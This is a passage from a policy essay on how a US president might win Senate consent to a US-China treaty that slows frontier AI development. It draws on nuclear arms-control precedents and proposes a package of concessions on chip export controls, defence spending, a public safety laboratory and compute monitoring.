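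To win Senate consent to nuclear treaties, presidents mostly promised to strengthen the United States, not to hold the other party back. The nearest precedent for a pledge that the other party would resent is Obama's 2010 letter, which promised senators missile defences that Moscow disliked. Russia stayed in New START anyway, but a ban on selling chips to China hurts China more directly than those defences hurt Russia.

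China's response to Amodei suggests how such a promise could wreck a deal. Stan (2026) reports in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* that the commerce ministry called his essay "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony in AI". Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, complained that Amodei wanted cooperation with China while openly trying to widen the American lead. The ministry was responding to a company executive rather than a government offer, so its negotiating position may be softer.

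A president may also need the controls to bargain with Beijing. Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argue that China won't accept a deal that keeps it permanently in second place, and that the United States should encourage a mutual deal by threatening to throttle China's AI development. The threat works only if the president can withdraw it in return for a deal, which he can't do if he has promised hawks that the controls will be permanent.

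Chip sellers would bear most of the cost. *A Strategy of Extraction* (Bauerle Danzman, 2026) reports that in August 2025 the Trump administration let Nvidia and AMD resume selling some advanced chips to China in return for 15 percent of the revenue. On those terms, every $1 billion of forgone sales costs the companies $850 million in revenue and the Treasury $150 million. In December the administration approved sales of a more capable chip. After these decisions, a hawk would want the controls written into statute, because a president can easily loosen them otherwise.

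The MIRI team proposes export controls that Beijing might accept. China would join the coalition, which would deny advanced chips and manufacturing tools to countries outside it. Hawks would get strict controls, but these would not apply to China, the country that worries them most.

### Defence spending outside AI

The most familiar concession is more money for ordinary weapons. Carter promised faster growth in defence spending to win support for SALT II, and Obama added at most $16 billion over ten years to help pass New START. A similar sum today, $1.6 billion a year, could reassure a senator worried about the overall military balance with China, but it would do little to reassure one worried about AI itself.

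"Outside AI" is also hard to define. Fujimoto and Benz describe defence contractors working with leading AI companies on command systems and other military tools. If Congress paid for a new drone fleet, the armed forces might soon ask for a better model to run it, which the treaty would block. The promise should therefore name items such as submarines, munitions or hardened air bases.

Some ordinary weapons could undermine verification as well. If the United States bought missiles that could destroy Chinese data centres without warning, Beijing would have a reason to hide its chips instead of declaring them.

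### A sample package for a pacing treaty

Suppose the United States and China agree to limit the computing that their leading AI companies use for capabilities research. A limit set as a share of total computing would soon stop constraining the companies. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the computing used in the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year. If a company's total computing grew that fast, 20 percent of it would exceed 66 percent of today's total in about nine months. Suppose the treaty therefore fixes the limit in chip-hours, at 20 percent of each country's total on the day of signing, and the parties review it every year as algorithms improve.

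The promises below are an inference from the nuclear record, and no government has offered them.

| Item | Promise | Legal form |
|---|---|---|
| Existing models | The armed forces and network defenders may run any model that exists at signing, but nobody may train new models on the results outside the limit | An understanding, which the United States would hand to China, and money in yearly spending acts |
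| Public laboratory | Ten years of work on safety, monitoring and cyber-defence, with its computing counted against the American limit | A statute with a charter, and several years' money at once |
| Monitoring | Money that grows each year, and a target for the smallest hidden cluster the agencies must be able to find | A first appropriation before the vote, then a statute |
| Certification | Intelligence chiefs judge Chinese compliance every year, and the president reports to the Senate within 60 days if they can't certify it | A binding condition in the resolution of ratification |
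| Readiness to resume | A written plan and a yearly exercise, with no special reserve of chips | A binding condition |
| Chip controls | Existing limits stay until China has passed three yearly certifications, after which the president may relax them | A statute |
| Other defence | $1.6 billion a year for named items | A defence authorization act, and a public letter from the appropriators of both houses |

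The treaty permits all seven items, but it permits the laboratory only because the laboratory's computing counts towards the limit. If the laboratory had an exemption equal to 5 percent of the national computing total, the real American limit would rise from 20 to 25 percent, and China would ask for the same exemption.

The laboratory, monitoring and other defence items would cost roughly $6 billion a year. That is close to the average of $5.3 billion a year that Congress gave stockpile stewardship between 1996 and 2008, though budgets were smaller then and a dollar bought more. The House would have to agree to the spending, so the table includes signatures from its appropriators, which Obama never had.

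The promises of money for the laboratory, the monitoring agencies and the armed forces would last better than the others, because those institutions would use the money every year and defend it. The resumption plan would probably decay as the Pacific test fleet did, but less would be lost because there is no special reserve. The main weakness is that the treaty's opponents could cut the monitoring money and then complain that nobody could certify compliance. The resolution should say that a shortfall caused by Congress is not a ground for withdrawal. A determined president could still leave, but the shortfall would be a less credible excuse.

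Most of the treaty's supporters could readily accept the laboratory and the monitoring. The military uses and the extra defence money would lose some Democratic votes, so a president shouldn't offer them until he knows which Republicans they would win over. Permanent chip controls, an exempt laboratory or a large chip reserve would each do more harm than the treaty does good, because they would drive China away or restore the research that the treaty slows.

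The chip controls are the concession most likely to fail. Beijing may refuse even three years of them, and hawks may see the planned end of the controls as a gift to China. But a temporary promise at least gives each side something and gives China a reason to pass its certifications.

### The case that no package would work

The test ban failed in 1999 partly because Clinton couldn't offer hawks the tests they wanted. An AI deal could leave a president in the same position. A senator who thinks only a better AI can counter a sophisticated one wants better models, which submarines and inspectors can't provide. If he also believes a lead of a few months could decide a war, one hidden violation would outweigh all the concessions he was offered.

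Fujimoto and Benz give more reasons to doubt that nuclear arms control methods will work for AI. They draw partly on an article by Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison, who point out that governments developed nuclear weapons, whereas private companies compete to develop AI. Nuclear weapons are also physical and changed over decades, while AI is digital and may have changed before diplomats finish negotiating. Inspectors also lack good instruments for AI. Under the INF Treaty, they could tell a banned Soviet SS-20 missile from a permitted SS-25, which looked the same from outside, by measuring neutrons. Nobody has an equivalent test that experts would accept as proof that an AI system is safe.

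On this view, the promises a president can easily make, such as yearly reports, won't persuade a serious hawk, and those that would, such as an unrestricted laboratory or lasting chip controls on China, would destroy the deal.

This argument is probably right, for now, as an objection to a full halt. The MIRI draft bans what hawks most want and makes withdrawal very difficult, so a president would have little to offer. The draft could pass only if many senators came to fear superintelligence more than they fear China, and they would then need few concessions.

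The argument is weaker against a pacing treaty. Both countries would keep improving their models, so hawks would only have to accept slower progress. Auditors would count chip-hours, which can be physically measured, and wouldn't have to prove that any model was safe. The package also doesn't have to win over the most committed hawks, because with every Democrat in favour, 11 of the 44 Republicans in the next Senate would be enough.

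Some of those Republicans may already see a danger in AI. Amodei thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk of a serious failure, if developers used the time well. A senator who half believes this already sees some benefit in the treaty, so the package only has to make up for what he thinks the armed forces would lose. The Joint Chiefs were in much the same position over the test ban in 1963. The president would do better to look for votes elsewhere than among senators who see no danger in AI, because they would gain nothing from the treaty.
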